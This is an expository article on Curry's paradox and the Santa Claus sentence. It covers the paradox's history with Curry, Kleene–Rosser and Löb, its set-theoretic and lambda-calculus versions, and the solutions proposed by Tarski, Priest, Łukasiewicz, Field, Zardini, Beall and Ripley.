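# Curry's paradox, the Santa Claus sentence and Löb's theorem

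## How can "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seem to prove that Santa Claus exists?

Curry's paradox is an argument that seems to prove any claim from nothing more than a sentence that refers to itself. It is named after the American logician Haskell Curry, who published a version of it in 1942. Its closest relatives are the Liar paradox, which derives a contradiction from the sentence "this sentence is false", and Russell's paradox, which derives one from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If Curry's argument works in a theory of truth or of sets, that theory proves every sentence of its own language, which makes it no more informative than a theory that proves nothing. Logicians call such a theory trivial.

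A Curry sentence is any sentence C that is equivalent to "if C is true, then P", where P can be any claim. A popular example is "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2020) calls the Santa Claus sentence in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*. A free textbook from the Open Logic Project introduces the same reasoning as "a clever proof that Santa Claus exists".

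### The argument in plain English

Let C be the Santa Claus sentence, and suppose that C is true. Then things are as C describes them, so if C is true, Santa Claus exists. By supposition, C is true, so Santa Claus exists.

The reasoning so far assumed that C is true, so it proves only a conditional, that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that conditional is C itself, so C has now been proved without assuming it. C is therefore true, and it follows from the conditional that Santa Claus exists.

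Calling the sentence false because there is no Santa Claus doesn't solve the problem, at least on the textbook account of "if", where a conditional is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. The first half of C is "C is true", so anyone who calls C false has also granted that it is true.

The argument is still faulty when P happens to be true. Lionel Shapiro and Jc Beall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), run it with "time is infinite". Perhaps time is infinite, but the existence of an odd English sentence is no evidence for it. Scha (2025), in *The paradoxicality of Curry*, suggests that the fault is that the argument doesn't depend on what its conclusion says. An ordinary proof that 0 = 0 relies on what "=" means, but the Curry proof doesn't use the meaning of "0 = 0" at all, and the same steps would prove 0 = 1.

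### The argument in symbols

T means "is true" and → means "if ... then", so C is the sentence T(C) → P. The proof has six lines.

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T(C) | assumption |
| 2 | T(C) → P | line 1, naive truth |
| 3 | P | lines 1 and 2, modus ponens |
| 4 | T(C) → P | lines 1 to 3, conditional proof |
| 5 | T(C) | line 4, naive truth |
| 6 | P | lines 4 and 5, modus ponens |

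Naive truth is the view that, for every sentence A, "A is true" and A are equivalent. It allows the step from T(C) to C (the sentence T(C) → P) at line 2 and the step back at line 5. Modus ponens is the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". Conditional proof is the rule that, after deriving B from the assumption A, we can conclude "if A then B" and drop the assumption.

Line 3 deserves a second look. It draws on the assumption twice, once directly and once by way of line 2. Bimbó (2006), in *Curry-Type Paradoxes*, compares this double use to a further principle, contraction, which is the step from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". Contraction merges two uses of A into one. A different version of the proof brings it into the open:

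1. Start from the truism T(C) → T(C).
2. By naive truth, replace the second T(C) with T(C) → P. This gives T(C) → (T(C) → P).
3. By contraction, T(C) → P.
4. By naive truth, T(C).
5. By modus ponens, P.

Modus ponens and conditional proof together yield contraction, so the two versions are not really rivals. Given A → (A → B), assume A. Modus ponens gives A → B, a second use gives B, and conditional proof then discharges the assumption to give A → B. Some logicians reject contraction, but they must also reject one of the other two rules, or the usual way of stating it.

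Neither proof uses the word "not". So even if a weaker account of negation could resolve the Liar and Russell's paradox, it would not by itself block these proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* point out that in a language whose only conditional is the textbook one, "if A then B" abbreviates "not A, or B", so the conditional itself involves negation. But the reasoning needs only the rules listed above, and many conditionals obey those rules without being defined this way.

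In classical logic, C and P can be true or false in four combinations, and "C if and only if (C → P)" is true only when both are true. (Bimbó sets out the truth table for a close variant, with the same result.) So a classical logician can avoid concluding P only by rejecting the equivalence.

### Where the paradox came from

Curry was mainly concerned with two systems of logic, his own combinatory logic and the lambda calculus of Alonzo Church at Princeton, rather than with truth. According to Seldin (2008), in *The Logic of Curry and Church*, both men set out to base logic and mathematics on functions instead of sets. Church hoped to avoid contradiction by restricting the law of excluded middle, the principle that either A or not A holds for every A. But in late 1934 two of his students, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, proved both systems inconsistent by rebuilding inside them Richard's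 paradox, an older puzzle about the numbers that finite phrases can define. They published the proof in 1935.

Church, Kleene and Rosser responded by dropping the logic from the system and keeping only the part that deals with functions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haskell Brooks Curry (1900-1982)*, Curry had always allowed that some of his systems might turn out inconsistent, and he instead spent several years analyzing the Kleene–Rosser proof to learn how to build a consistent one. That work led to the simpler paradox, which appeared in Curry's *The inconsistency of certain formal logics* (1942). The paper derives the inconsistency by a "very much simpler argument" from much weaker hypotheses. Curry admitted that his argument rested on an entirely different principle from Kleene and Rosser's, but he kept their title out of deference to them. "Inconsistent" in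 that title means that every formula has a proof, which is what "trivial" means here.

Curry credited his central idea to Rudolf Carnap, although the passage he cites contains nothing like his proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry on Curry's Paradox* suggests that Curry may have tried a property involving implication because of Carnap's observation that Kurt Gödel's method for constructing a sentence about its own unprovability works for any property the system can express. Carnap's observation also shows that the paradox doesn't depend on the English word "this", since a theory with enough arithmetic to assign numbers to its own sentences can build sentences that refer to themselves without any such word.

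The name "Curry's paradox" seems to have first appeared in Frederic Fitch's 1952 textbook, and Fitch also gave the version for sets. Peter Geach and Martin Löb published the first versions to use truth alone in 1955. Löb's comes at the end of a paper about provability, *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb 1955). In a few lines, he derives the truth of every sentence from "If this sentence is true, then so is A". He remarks that the derivation never uses the word "not", so it can test formal systems that have no symbol for negation. Some authors therefore call the puzzle "Löb's paradox", though Löb credited the idea to his referee, whom historians have since identified as Henkin. Medieval and late scholastic logicians had already discussed precursors of the puzzle.

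### The version for sets

Naive comprehension is the principle that every condition determines a set of exactly the things that meet it. Take the condition "if x is a member of x, then P" and form the set

c = {x : x ∈ x → P}.

By naive comprehension, c is a member of itself if and only if it meets the condition, so c ∈ c is equivalent to c ∈ c → P. That makes "c ∈ c" a Curry sentence, with membership in the place of truth. Suppose c ∈ c. Then c ∈ c → P, and modus ponens gives P. Conditional proof therefore gives c ∈ c → P without the supposition. This means that c meets the condition, so c ∈ c, and P follows by modus ponens.

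In *Santa Exists!*, Dorais presents this as a theorem in the first week of a set theory course, with "Santa exists" for P. If Santa does not exist, the set is Russell's, because "if x ∈ x, then Santa exists" is true exactly when x is not a member of itself. Dorais first thought the advantage of Curry's version was that it does not need excluded middle. The logician Andreas Blass commented that Russell's paradox does not need it either, and Dorais agreed that the real difference is that Curry's version does not use negation.

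### The version for functions and programs

In the lambda calculus, λx.M is the function that takes x to M, and writing one term after another means applying the first to the second, so that (λx.x²)3 comes to 9. The original calculus had no types: any term could apply to any other, itself included. Add a symbol for implication, and let

h = λx.(x x → P).

This function takes any x, applies x to itself, and returns the claim that the result implies P. Applying h to itself substitutes h for x, which gives h h = (h h → P). Since h h equals the claim that h h implies P, the familiar steps prove P.

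The trick generalises. A fixed-point combinator is a term Y such that Y F = F(Y F) for every F, and one such term is

Y = λf.(λx.f(x x))(λx.f(x x)).

If F is the function λz.(z → P), then Y F = (Y F → P), and working out Y F leads back to h h. Curry called Y the "paradoxical combinator". Bimbó finds the label misleading, with some reason, since Y causes no paradox in a calculus without logical symbols and is a standard way to define a function in terms of itself.

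Computer scientists also use this pattern. A program's type describes what it takes in and gives out, so a program of type A → B turns an A into a B. *Typechecking Is Undecidable When 'Type' Is a Type* (Reinhold 1989) describes the propositions-as-types analogy, in which each type is also a proposition and a program of that type is a proof of it. Applying a function corresponds to modus ponens, and forming one with λ corresponds to conditional proof.

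Suppose a language has a type C equivalent to C → P. Let x be a variable of type C. Then x also has type C → P, so the application x x has type P, and the function λx.(x x) has type C → P. But that is as good as type C, so the function may take itself as input:

(λx.(x x))(λx.(x x)) has type P.

P was arbitrary, so every type now contains a program and every proposition has a "proof". But evaluating the program for "Santa Claus exists" replaces each x in x x with λx.(x x), which gives back the original expression, so the program runs forever and never produces any evidence.

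The problem comes from the term x x, which uses its variable twice, and this is contraction again. Combinatory logic has an operator W that copies an input, defined by W x y = x y y, and the type of W is the law of contraction, (A → (A → B)) → (A → B).

Typed languages can allow the copying as long as they exclude the type C. In the simplest systems, a type is a finite expression built from basic types with arrows. No such expression can equal a longer one that contains it, so no type can serve as C, and x x has no type. In 1958, Curry and Robert Feys published the first proof that every typed term has a normal form, a form that cannot be evaluated further.

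A type theory can easily become inconsistent by allowing too many types. Curry thought for a while that any term could safely serve as a type. In 1954 he spent nearly five months trying to prove that system consistent, and he later proved it inconsistent. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a theory with a type of all types, including itself, and Jean-Yves Girard proved it inconsistent the next year. Girard used a different paradox, but the inconsistency took the same form. Reinhold explains that the theory contains a proof of the absurd proposition, and that evaluating this proof never reaches a normal form.

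Proof assistants, which check formal mathematical proofs, have to be stricter about recursive types than ordinary programming languages. Coq, now called Rocq, grew out of the calculus of constructions, a typed system in which every evaluation ends. Coq lets users define new types by recursion, but it rejects definitions like that of C, in which a value of the new type would contain a function that takes the new type as input. Haskell, a programming language named after Curry, accepts a definition of C, so a Haskell program of a given type doesn't guarantee that the matching proposition is true.

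### Keeping the logic and restricting truth or sets

Philosophers who give the most conservative answers keep classical logic and deny that naive truth or naive comprehension always holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arguments for and against most of these answers are the same as for the Liar and Russell's paradox.

In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski proposed handling truth with a hierarchy of languages. The bottom language has no word for truth. The next has a predicate "true₀" that applies only to bottom-level sentences, the one above that has "true₁", and so on. In this hierarchy, the Santa Claus sentence C becomes "if C is true₀, then Santa Claus exists". Because C contains "true₀", it is not a bottom-level sentence, so it is not true₀. Its first half is therefore false, which makes the whole conditional true, but only true₁. Line 5 of the proof needs C to be true₀,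 so the proof stops at line 4.

Tarski gives up the ordinary word "true", which has no subscript. Saul Kripke illustrated the problem in 1975 with an example from the Watergate scandal. Suppose John Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same of Dean. Each remark would have to be a level above the other, which is impossible. Yet both are good English, and if Nixon has also said something true about Watergate, Dean's remark is false. The hierarchy also rules out any claim about truth at all levels at once, since such a claim would need a level above all of them. Later classical theories, such as contextualist ones in which what "true" covers depends on the occasion, drop the fixed subscripts but still restrict the equivalence between A and "A is true".

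We give up less by applying the restriction to sets. Standard set theory, which descends from Ernst Zermelo's 1908 axioms, lets a condition define a set only from the members of an existing set. Given a set A, we can form d = {x ∈ A : x ∈ x → P}. The Curry argument then proves only that if d ∈ A, then P. If P is false, d is not in A. Since A could be any set, this proves that no set contains everything. We lose the universal set and the simple idea that every condition defines a set, but most mathematicians manage without either.

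Type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced, makes x ∈ x ungrammatical by sorting sets into levels and allowing membership only from one level to the next. But this creates duplicates, since each level has its own empty set, and leaves no way to talk about all sets together. In programming, simple types rule out Y and therefore unlimited recursion. Even so, Reinhold notes that the polymorphic lambda calculus, a typed calculus in which every evaluation ends, can express every numeric function that second-order arithmetic proves to be defined for all inputs. In 1989, nobody knew of an uncontrived computable function that always gives an answer but falls outside that class.

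Fitch tried restricting proofs instead. In the version for properties, his rules allow the derivation of line 4 but block the step to line 5 because of features of the whole derivation. So a reader can no longer judge a step from just that step and the lines it cites.

Curry thought it a mistake to banish the paradoxical terms. He wrote that their presence "is an advantage", because a system that contains them can be used to analyse the paradox. He also disliked changing the logic of "if", since the available alternatives seemed to him either ad hoc or inadequate for mathematics. His own answer was that h h is a meaningful term but denotes something other than a proposition, while the rules of the proof hold only for propositions. This answer requires a way to determine which terms do denote propositions. Curry and his collaborators tried to provide one with axioms inside the logic, but most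 of the resulting systems later proved inconsistent too.

His answer needs adjusting to fit the Santa Claus sentence, because C is a sentence, not a name. On the adjusted view, C has a meaning but expresses no proposition. Laurence Goldstein defended a view of this kind in 2000. But if C expresses no proposition, then C is not true. The first half of C, "C is true", then seems false, and a classical conditional with a false first half is true. A defender of the view has to explain why "C is true" expresses something false when the defender says it, while C, which contains the same words, expresses no proposition.

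## Can a logic keep naive truth by giving up contraction?

Other philosophers keep the unrestricted equivalence between C and "C is true" and change the logic instead, looking for the mistake among the rules for "if". Most think the mistake is contraction, the step that merges two uses of an assumption into one. Since naive truth makes T(C) and C interchangeable, we can write C for both. C is then equivalent to C → P.

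### Why accepting contradictions is not enough

Let L be the Liar sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it describes, so it is true. Dialetheists, who hold that some contradictions are true, conclude that L is both true and false. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so they use a paraconsistent logic, in which it does not.

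The same treatment fails for the Santa Claus sentence, C. If we accept C as both true and false, its falsity doesn't stop us from deriving P, because modus ponens requires only its truth. From C we get C → P, and the two together give P. Every claim has its own Curry sentence, so anyone who accepts all Curry sentences must accept every claim.

In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Geach warned that "a queer sort of negation" would not resolve the paradox. Anyone who wants to keep naive truth or naive classes, he wrote, must "modify the elementary rules of inference relating to 'if'". Robert Meyer, Richard Routley and Michael Dunn repeated the warning in 1979, using as examples E and R, two relevant logics, which require some connection between the two halves of a true conditional. Neither logic lets a contradiction entail everything, but both contain contraction,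 so naive truth makes them trivial.

Meyer, Routley and Dunn also gave a version of the proof that never mentions contraction:

1. Start from the law "if C and (C → P), then P".
2. Replace C → P with its equivalent, C. This gives "if C and C, then P".
3. "C and C" is equivalent to C, so C → P.
4. That is equivalent to C, so C.
5. By modus ponens, P.

Line 1 is a law, stated as a single conditional, and is easy to confuse with modus ponens, which is a rule. A logic can have the rule without the law. A defender of naive truth who wants to keep modus ponens and the usual "and" must therefore give up the law as well as contraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes mention another relevant logic, RWX, that lacks contraction and still becomes trivial.

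### Priest's conditional

Graham Priest, the best-known dialetheist, answered with a conditional that has modus ponens but lacks both contraction and the law. Logicians usually interpret such a conditional using impossible worlds as well as possible ones. "If A then B" is true at the actual world when B is true at every world where A is true. To be valid, an argument need only preserve truth at the possible worlds. Modus ponens is valid because the actual world is among the worlds the conditional covers.

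At an impossible world, however, conditionals don't have to follow this rule. Suppose that C and C → P are both true at one such world, but P is not. Then C → P is not true at the actual world, because C is true without P at the impossible one. So C is not true at the actual world either, as we wanted. But C → (C → P) is true at the actual world, because C → P is true at every world where C is. Contraction would let us infer C → P from this, even though C → P is not true at the actual world.

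This blocks the proof, but Priest (2017), in *What If?*, himself calls it much more complex than its main dialetheist rival. The rival reads the "if" of naive truth as the textbook "not A, or B" and gives up modus ponens for that conditional. Priest found no decisive reason to prefer either approach for the paradoxes of truth, but he preferred the rival for sets.

### Must the Liar and Curry's paradox have the same solution?

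Priest says that the Liar sentence is both true and false, but he denies that the Santa Claus sentence is true. Critics find this hard to reconcile with his principle of uniform solution, that paradoxes of the same kind must have the same kind of solution.

The critics can point to an observation Arthur Prior made in 1955. Here ⊙A means "not A" in the Liar and "A → P" in Curry's paradox. Each paradox has a sentence A equivalent to ⊙A, and both proofs rely on the same two principles.

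| Principle | Name when ⊙A is "not A" | Name when ⊙A is "A → P" |
|---|---|---|
| A and ⊙A together give P | explosion | modus ponens |
| If A entails ⊙A, then ⊙A holds | reductio | contraction |

Priest rejects explosion in response to the Liar and contraction in response to Curry's paradox, although the two arguments share a pattern. He defends the different treatments by arguing that the paradoxes are of different kinds, which he distinguishes using what he calls the inclosure schema. An inclosure paradox involves a totality, such as all the true sentences, and an operation that takes any suitable part of it to a new item. One argument shows that the new item lies outside the part, and another shows that it lies inside the totality. When the operation is applied to the whole totality, it yields something both inside and outside it. The Liar fits this schema, but Curry's paradox does not,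 because its argument shows only that the Curry sentence is inside the totality.

Jc Beall objects that the missing half appears when P is false. If C → P holds and P does not, then C is not true, so the sentence also falls outside. Scha notes that in many logics a Curry sentence with a contradictory P is equivalent to its own negation. Priest answers that a paradox is an argument, not a sentence, and that two different arguments can end in the same sentence. Beall's version adds the premise "not P", which the Curry argument never uses. Priest compares this to the way some cubic equations become quadratic when the leading coefficient is zero, which does not make cubics in general quadratic.

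Priest's schema does separate the two paradoxes, but Prior's pattern joins them and seems just as good a way to sort paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better defence, which questions whether a uniform solution must reject the same principle each time. If reductio and contraction look valid for unrelated reasons, we may trust one and distrust the other. The charge has force only if both depend on a common mistake.

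### Łukasiewicz's logic and the need for infinitely many values

We can also drop contraction without accepting any contradictions. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz devised a logic with a third value between true and false because he thought that some claims about the future are not yet either. Write 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for the value in between. If A has the value a and B has the value b, then

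A → B has the value min(1, 1 − a + b).

A conditional is fully true if its consequent is at least as true as its antecedent. Otherwise, it falls short of full truth by the difference between the two.

Let P be false, with value 0, and let c be the value of C. Since C is equivalent to C → P, c = 1 − c, so c = ½. Then C → (C → P) has the value min(1, 1 − ½ + ½) = 1, but C → P has the value ½. Contraction is therefore invalid, because it would let us infer C → P from C → (C → P). Modus ponens is still valid, because if A and A → B both have the value 1, so does B.

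Smith (2010), in *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field*, points out that this success depends on an odd choice. Łukasiewicz made a conditional true when both its halves are undecided, though one would expect it to be undecided too. This choice is needed for "if A then A" to always be true, but it also makes "if A then not A" true whenever A is undecided.

This success doesn't extend to a doubled Curry sentence D, equivalent to D → (D → P). If P is false and D has the value d, the inner conditional has the value 1 − d and the whole has the value min(1, 2 − 2d). D must have the same value as the whole, so d = ⅔, which the three-valued logic lacks. Setting d to 0 or ½ gives the whole the value 1, and setting it to 1 gives 0, so D can have no value while P is false. P must therefore be true, whatever P is.

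Replacing ½ with two values, ⅓ and ⅔, doesn't help. The resulting four-valued logic lacks ½, so it already fails on the original sentence C. In general, a sentence with n nested conditionals needs a value d such that d = n(1 − d), which gives

d = n/(n + 1).

The values required are ½, ⅔, ¾, ⅘ and so on, so a logic with finitely many evenly spaced values always lacks at least one of them. Moh Shaw-Kwei proved in 1954 that every finite version fails. *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency* (Bacon 2011) explains this failure in terms of proofs. Each finite version contains a weaker form of contraction that reduces n + 1 nested conditionals to n. In the three-valued logic, three uses of an assumption reduce to two, which is enough to run Curry's argument on the doubled sentence.

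If every real number from 0 to 1 is a truth value, all these sentences have a value. Smith describes a theorem of Hartry Field's that generalises this. As long as the language has no quantifiers ("for some" and "for all"), we can add naive truth to a classical theory without changing what it implies about other matters. But Smith asks what the extra values mean. We can easily understand a claim that isn't yet true or false, but infinitely many grades of not yet being either are much harder to understand.

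### What goes wrong with arithmetic

Quantifiers cause a worse problem, because they allow a sentence that doesn't specify how many nested conditionals it involves. Let G be equivalent to "for some number n, n nested conditionals lead from G to P", where P is again false. If G has the value g, the claim for each n has the value min(1, n(1 − g)). A "for some" sentence takes the highest value that its instances reach or approach.

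If g is less than 1, however slightly, a large enough n gives an instance with the value 1, so G has the value 1 too. But if g is 1, every instance has the value 0, and so does G. Therefore, no real number can be the value of G.

Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, proved that arithmetic with naive truth in this logic is ω-inconsistent. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a certain property but also proves that each particular number (0, 1, 2 and so on) lacks it. Such a theory may still be consistent, but it can't describe the ordinary numbers. Here the theory proves that some number of nestings leads from G to P, although if any particular number did, modus ponens would yield P, which is false.

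In *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000) studied the same combination. It is consistent with naive truth alone, but as Smith reports, they also showed that two natural additions make it inconsistent. One allows mathematical induction for properties that involve truth. The other lets truth distribute over the connectives, so that, for example, "not A" is true exactly when A is not.

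Bacon traces the ω-inconsistency to a single rule about "if" and "some", which leads from "if A, then some number is F" to "there is some number such that, if A, then it is F". By the definition of G, if G, then for some n, n nestings of "if G" lead to P. The rule moves "some n" to the front, so the first "if G" joins the others, making n + 1 nestings. Some number of nestings therefore leads to P, which is the definition of G, so G is proved without any assumption. Bacon identifies two fairly strong logics that lack the rule, but leaves open whether either can support naive truth together with the ordinary numbers.

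### Field's conditional

Field wanted to combine naive truth with quantifiers and the ordinary numbers, so in *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008) he replaced Łukasiewicz's conditional with his own. His logic is paracomplete: it does not assert "A or not A" for every A. He returns to the values 0, ½ and 1, but assigns them to conditionals through an endless series of stages, each revising the one before.

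- At stage 0, every conditional has the value ½.
- At each next stage, A → B gets 1 if the value of A at the previous stage was no higher than that of B. Otherwise it gets 0.
- After an endless run of stages comes a limit stage. There A → B gets 1 if, from some point in the run onwards, A was never higher than B. It gets 0 if, from some point onwards, A was always higher. If neither is the case, it gets ½.

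At every stage, a method of Kripke's gives "A is true" the same value as A. The theory includes a sentence if its value eventually becomes 1 and stays there.

Let P have the value 0 at every stage. At stage 0, C has the value ½, as all conditionals do. Since ½ is higher than 0, C gets 0 at stage 1. C is now no higher than P, so it gets 1 at stage 2. That makes it higher than P, so it goes back to 0 at stage 3. C keeps alternating between 1 and 0 through the finite stages. Because it never settles, it returns to ½ at the first limit stage, ω, which comes after all the finite ones, and the cycle starts again.

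| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ... | ω | ω + 1 | ω + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ... | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| C → (C → P) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value of C never settles, so Field's theory contains neither C nor its negation. The value of C → (C → P), in the bottom row, does settle at 1, because C and C → P always have the same value. The theory therefore contains C → (C → P) but not C → P, so contraction fails.

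Modus ponens remains valid. If A → B stays at 1, then from some stage on the value of A never exceeds that of B, so if A also stays at 1, B must too. Field can therefore accept the first three lines of the six-line proof, which derive P from the assumption that C is true. The fourth line uses conditional proof to turn this derivation into the conditional "if C is true, then P". Conditional proof fails because this conditional is C itself, whose value never settles.

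In *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, Stern (2024) would rather weaken naive truth than give up conditional proof. On his view, what makes a conditional fit for reasoning is that "if A then B" holds exactly when B follows from A. Without conditional proof, we could show that B follows from A and still not be entitled to say "if A then B".

Field replies that conditional proof is valid only where excluded middle holds. If B follows from A, then "if A then B" holds when A is true and when A is false. To conclude that it always holds, we need to know that A is either true or false, and Field doubts this about C. Where excluded middle holds for both A and B, as in mathematics and physics, his conditional behaves like the textbook one and conditional proof is available.

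This reply answers much of the objection, but we can't always tell which sentences are safe. Whether Dean's remark about Nixon is paradoxical depends on what else Nixon said. So when we reason about what other people have said, we may not know whether we are entitled to use conditional proof.

### Counting how often we use an assumption

Elia Zardini's 2011 theory keeps both modus ponens and conditional proof but rejects structural contraction, the rule that whatever follows from an assumption used twice follows from it used once. A conclusion that follows from two uses of C therefore may not follow from one.

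The six-line proof then stops at line 3. P follows from two uses of C, one as C itself and one as C → P, but not from one use. Conditional proof can discharge one of the two uses, but the resulting C → P still depends on the other. Discharging that as well gives only C → (C → P), which is equivalent to the truism C → C.

The usual Liar proof also uses its assumption twice, once to get L and once to get "L is not true". So Zardini can blame the same mistake for both paradoxes, which makes his solution uniform. It is less clear why an assumption can't be used twice, since supposing a second time that the world is a certain way seems to add nothing. Zardini answers that paradoxical sentences describe unstable states of affairs, which lead to consequences they can't coexist with.

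Without contraction, the number of times a premise is used matters, so a logic can distinguish two kinds of "and". If each premise is like a voucher that works once, additive "and" is like a voucher that the holder can exchange for coffee or tea, but not both. Multiplicative "and" is like getting both drinks, which takes two vouchers. "A and A" is therefore no stronger than A when "and" is additive, but it is stronger when "and" is multiplicative, because it provides A twice.

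This distinction blocks the proof by Meyer, Routley and Dunn, because two of its steps require different kinds of "and". Their law, "if C and (C → P), then P", uses C and C → P together, so it holds only for multiplicative "and". Their third step replaces "C and C" with C, which works only for additive "and".

The problem arises with "every", which is like an "and" with infinitely many parts, so it too has an additive and a multiplicative form. *Non-contractive logics, paradoxes, and multiplicative quantifiers* (Nicolai, Piazza and Tesi 2022) proves that naive truth is consistent in a logic without contraction if the quantifiers are additive. But Zardini thinks additive connectives don't fit his solution, so he used multiplicative quantifiers. With those, his theory turned out to be inconsistent.

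The inconsistency comes from vacuous quantifiers, as in "for every x, snow is white", where x doesn't appear in "snow is white". In multiplicative form, this sentence provides "snow is white" infinitely many times. Two infinite supplies contain no more copies than one infinite supply does, so we can use the whole sentence as often as we like, which brings contraction back.

Nicolai and colleagues use this to rebuild the Liar, and a Curry version is just as easy. Let K be the sentence "if, for every x, K is true, then P", and assume "for every x, K is true". We may use this assumption twice. One use gives K and the other gives K's antecedent, so P follows. Conditional proof then gives K with no assumptions left, so we can repeat the proof for every x. This gives "for every x, K is true", and P follows by modus ponens.

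Nicolai and colleagues prove that the logic with multiplicative quantifiers is consistent when it has no truth predicate. So unless Zardini finds a principled way to restrict vacuous multiplicative quantifiers, he must choose between naive truth with additive quantifiers, which he doesn't want, and multiplicative quantifiers without naive truth.

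## Does the paradox return when "if" is replaced by "it follows that"?

Field and Priest give up conditional proof, so in their theories P can follow from C even when "if C, then P" doesn't hold. A version of the paradox that uses "follows from" instead of "if" threatens this solution.

### A sentence about its own consequences

Let V be the sentence "P follows validly from V". In *Two flavors of Curry's paradox* (2011), Beall and Murzi call the resulting puzzle the validity Curry, or v-Curry. Bruno Whittle and Lionel Shapiro had independently pointed to it. Michael Clark gives a similar, older argument, which he attributes to the medieval author known as Pseudo-Scotus: "This argument is valid. Therefore, 1 + 1 = 3."

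Write Val(A, B) for "B follows validly from A", so that V is the sentence Val(V, P). The proof needs two rules:

- **Validity proof:** if B follows from A, then Val(A, B) holds without any assumption.
- **Validity detachment:** B follows from A and Val(A, B) together.

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | assumption |
| 2 | Val(V, P) | line 1, definition of V |
| 3 | P | lines 1 and 2, validity detachment |
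| 4 | Val(V, P) | lines 1 to 3, validity proof |
| 5 | V | line 4, definition of V |
| 6 | P | lines 4 and 5, validity detachment |

These lines match the original six-line proof, with validity proof replacing conditional proof and validity detachment replacing modus ponens. But V contains no "if", so a new theory of conditionals doesn't automatically help.

Field can say that "if A then B" requires more than that B follows from A. The same claim is much harder to defend for "B follows from A", which seems to be true whenever B does follow from A. Giving up validity detachment looks no better, since someone who accepts both A and that B follows from A seems committed to B.

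Theories without conditional proof already had a related difficulty. We expect valid arguments to preserve truth, so that if B follows validly from A, then if A is true, so is B. Modus ponens is valid, so P follows validly from "C and (C → P)". If valid arguments preserve truth, we get the conditional "if C and (C → P), then P", the law that Meyer, Routley and Dunn used to prove P. Beall and Murzi report that Field and Beall responded by denying that valid arguments always preserve truth, at least when truth preservation is expressed with this conditional.

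Rejecting structural contraction would stop this proof at line 3, just as it stops the original. Beall and Murzi think this is the most natural answer for people who already reject contraction for "if", though they don't endorse it. They note that Cantor's theorem, which says that every set has more subsets than members, also depends on structural contraction. Anyone who wants to keep the theorem must explain why contraction is safe in Cantor's proof but not in this one.

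### Giving up modus ponens

Another family of answers keeps contraction and objects to the last step, from C and C → P to P. Take the values 0, ½ and 1 again, but let

A → B have the value max(1 − a, b).

This conditional is the textbook "not A, or B", extended to three values. If P is false, with value 0, then the value c of C must satisfy c = max(1 − c, 0) = 1 − c, so C has the value ½. The doubled sentence D, which has no value in Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, also gets ½, as does G, which has no value even in the infinitely valued one.

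Which arguments are valid depends on how we read the value ½. On the dialetheist reading, a sentence with the value ½ is both true and false, and we can accept it because it is at least true. An argument is valid if its conclusion has at least the value ½ whenever all its premises do. C and C → P both have the value ½, but P has the value 0, so modus ponens is invalid. A conditional whose first half has the value 0 has the value 1, so C can never have the value 0 and is therefore provable. Beall defends a logic without modus ponens in a 2015 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses.

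Giving up modus ponens is a smaller loss than it may seem. It can fail only when A and A → B are acceptable but B is not, which requires A to have the value ½, meaning that A is both true and false. Beall argues that a weaker principle can still limit which combinations of sentences we may accept and reject together, which is what we need modus ponens for.

The v-Curry is harder for this approach to handle. If we treat Val the way Beall treats "if", the theory proves V, which is the sentence Val(V, P). It therefore proves that the argument from V to P is valid, although by its own standard P doesn't follow from V. Beall and Murzi acknowledge this as an apparent difficulty for Beall's programme.

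### Giving up transitivity

Ripley (2013), in *Paradoxes and failures of cut*, uses the same three values but judges premises and conclusions by different standards. Premises must meet a strict standard, the value 1, while conclusions need only meet a tolerant one, the value ½ or more. An argument is therefore invalid only if its premises can all have the value 1 while its conclusion has the value 0. On this definition:

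- C is provable, because it never has the value 0.
- P follows from C, because C never has the value 1 when P has the value 0.
- P is not provable, because it can have the value 0.

Ripley therefore gives up transitivity (also called cut), the rule that if A is provable and B follows from A, then B is provable. A proof of C shows only that C meets the tolerant standard, which isn't enough for C to serve as a premise. Modus ponens remains valid as an argument, since B has the value 1 whenever A and A → B do. Every classically valid argument stays valid, even for sentences about truth, and naive truth holds without restriction.

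The v-Curry derivation fails at the same step. V is provable and P follows from V, but without transitivity we can't combine these to prove P. Ripley can therefore keep both rules for validity. He can also prove that valid arguments preserve truth, which Field has to deny.

Ripley explains how transitivity could fail by treating validity as a constraint on what we may accept and reject (his terms are "assert" and "deny"). B follows from A when we can't coherently accept A and reject B, and A is provable when we can't coherently reject A. So we can't coherently reject C, and we can't coherently accept C while rejecting P. But we can still coherently reject P, as long as we neither accept nor reject C.

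Transitivity rules this out, because it implies that any coherent set of attitudes leaves room to accept or to reject each further sentence. Greg Restall defends this assumption by arguing that rejecting a sentence just takes it out of consideration, so if we can't coherently accept it, rejecting it must be safe. Ripley replies that rejecting a sentence can also limit what else we can accept. If we reject "Melbourne is bigger than Darwin", we can no longer accept both that Melbourne is bigger than Brisbane and that Brisbane is bigger than Darwin. So rejecting a sentence isn't necessarily safe just because accepting it is not.

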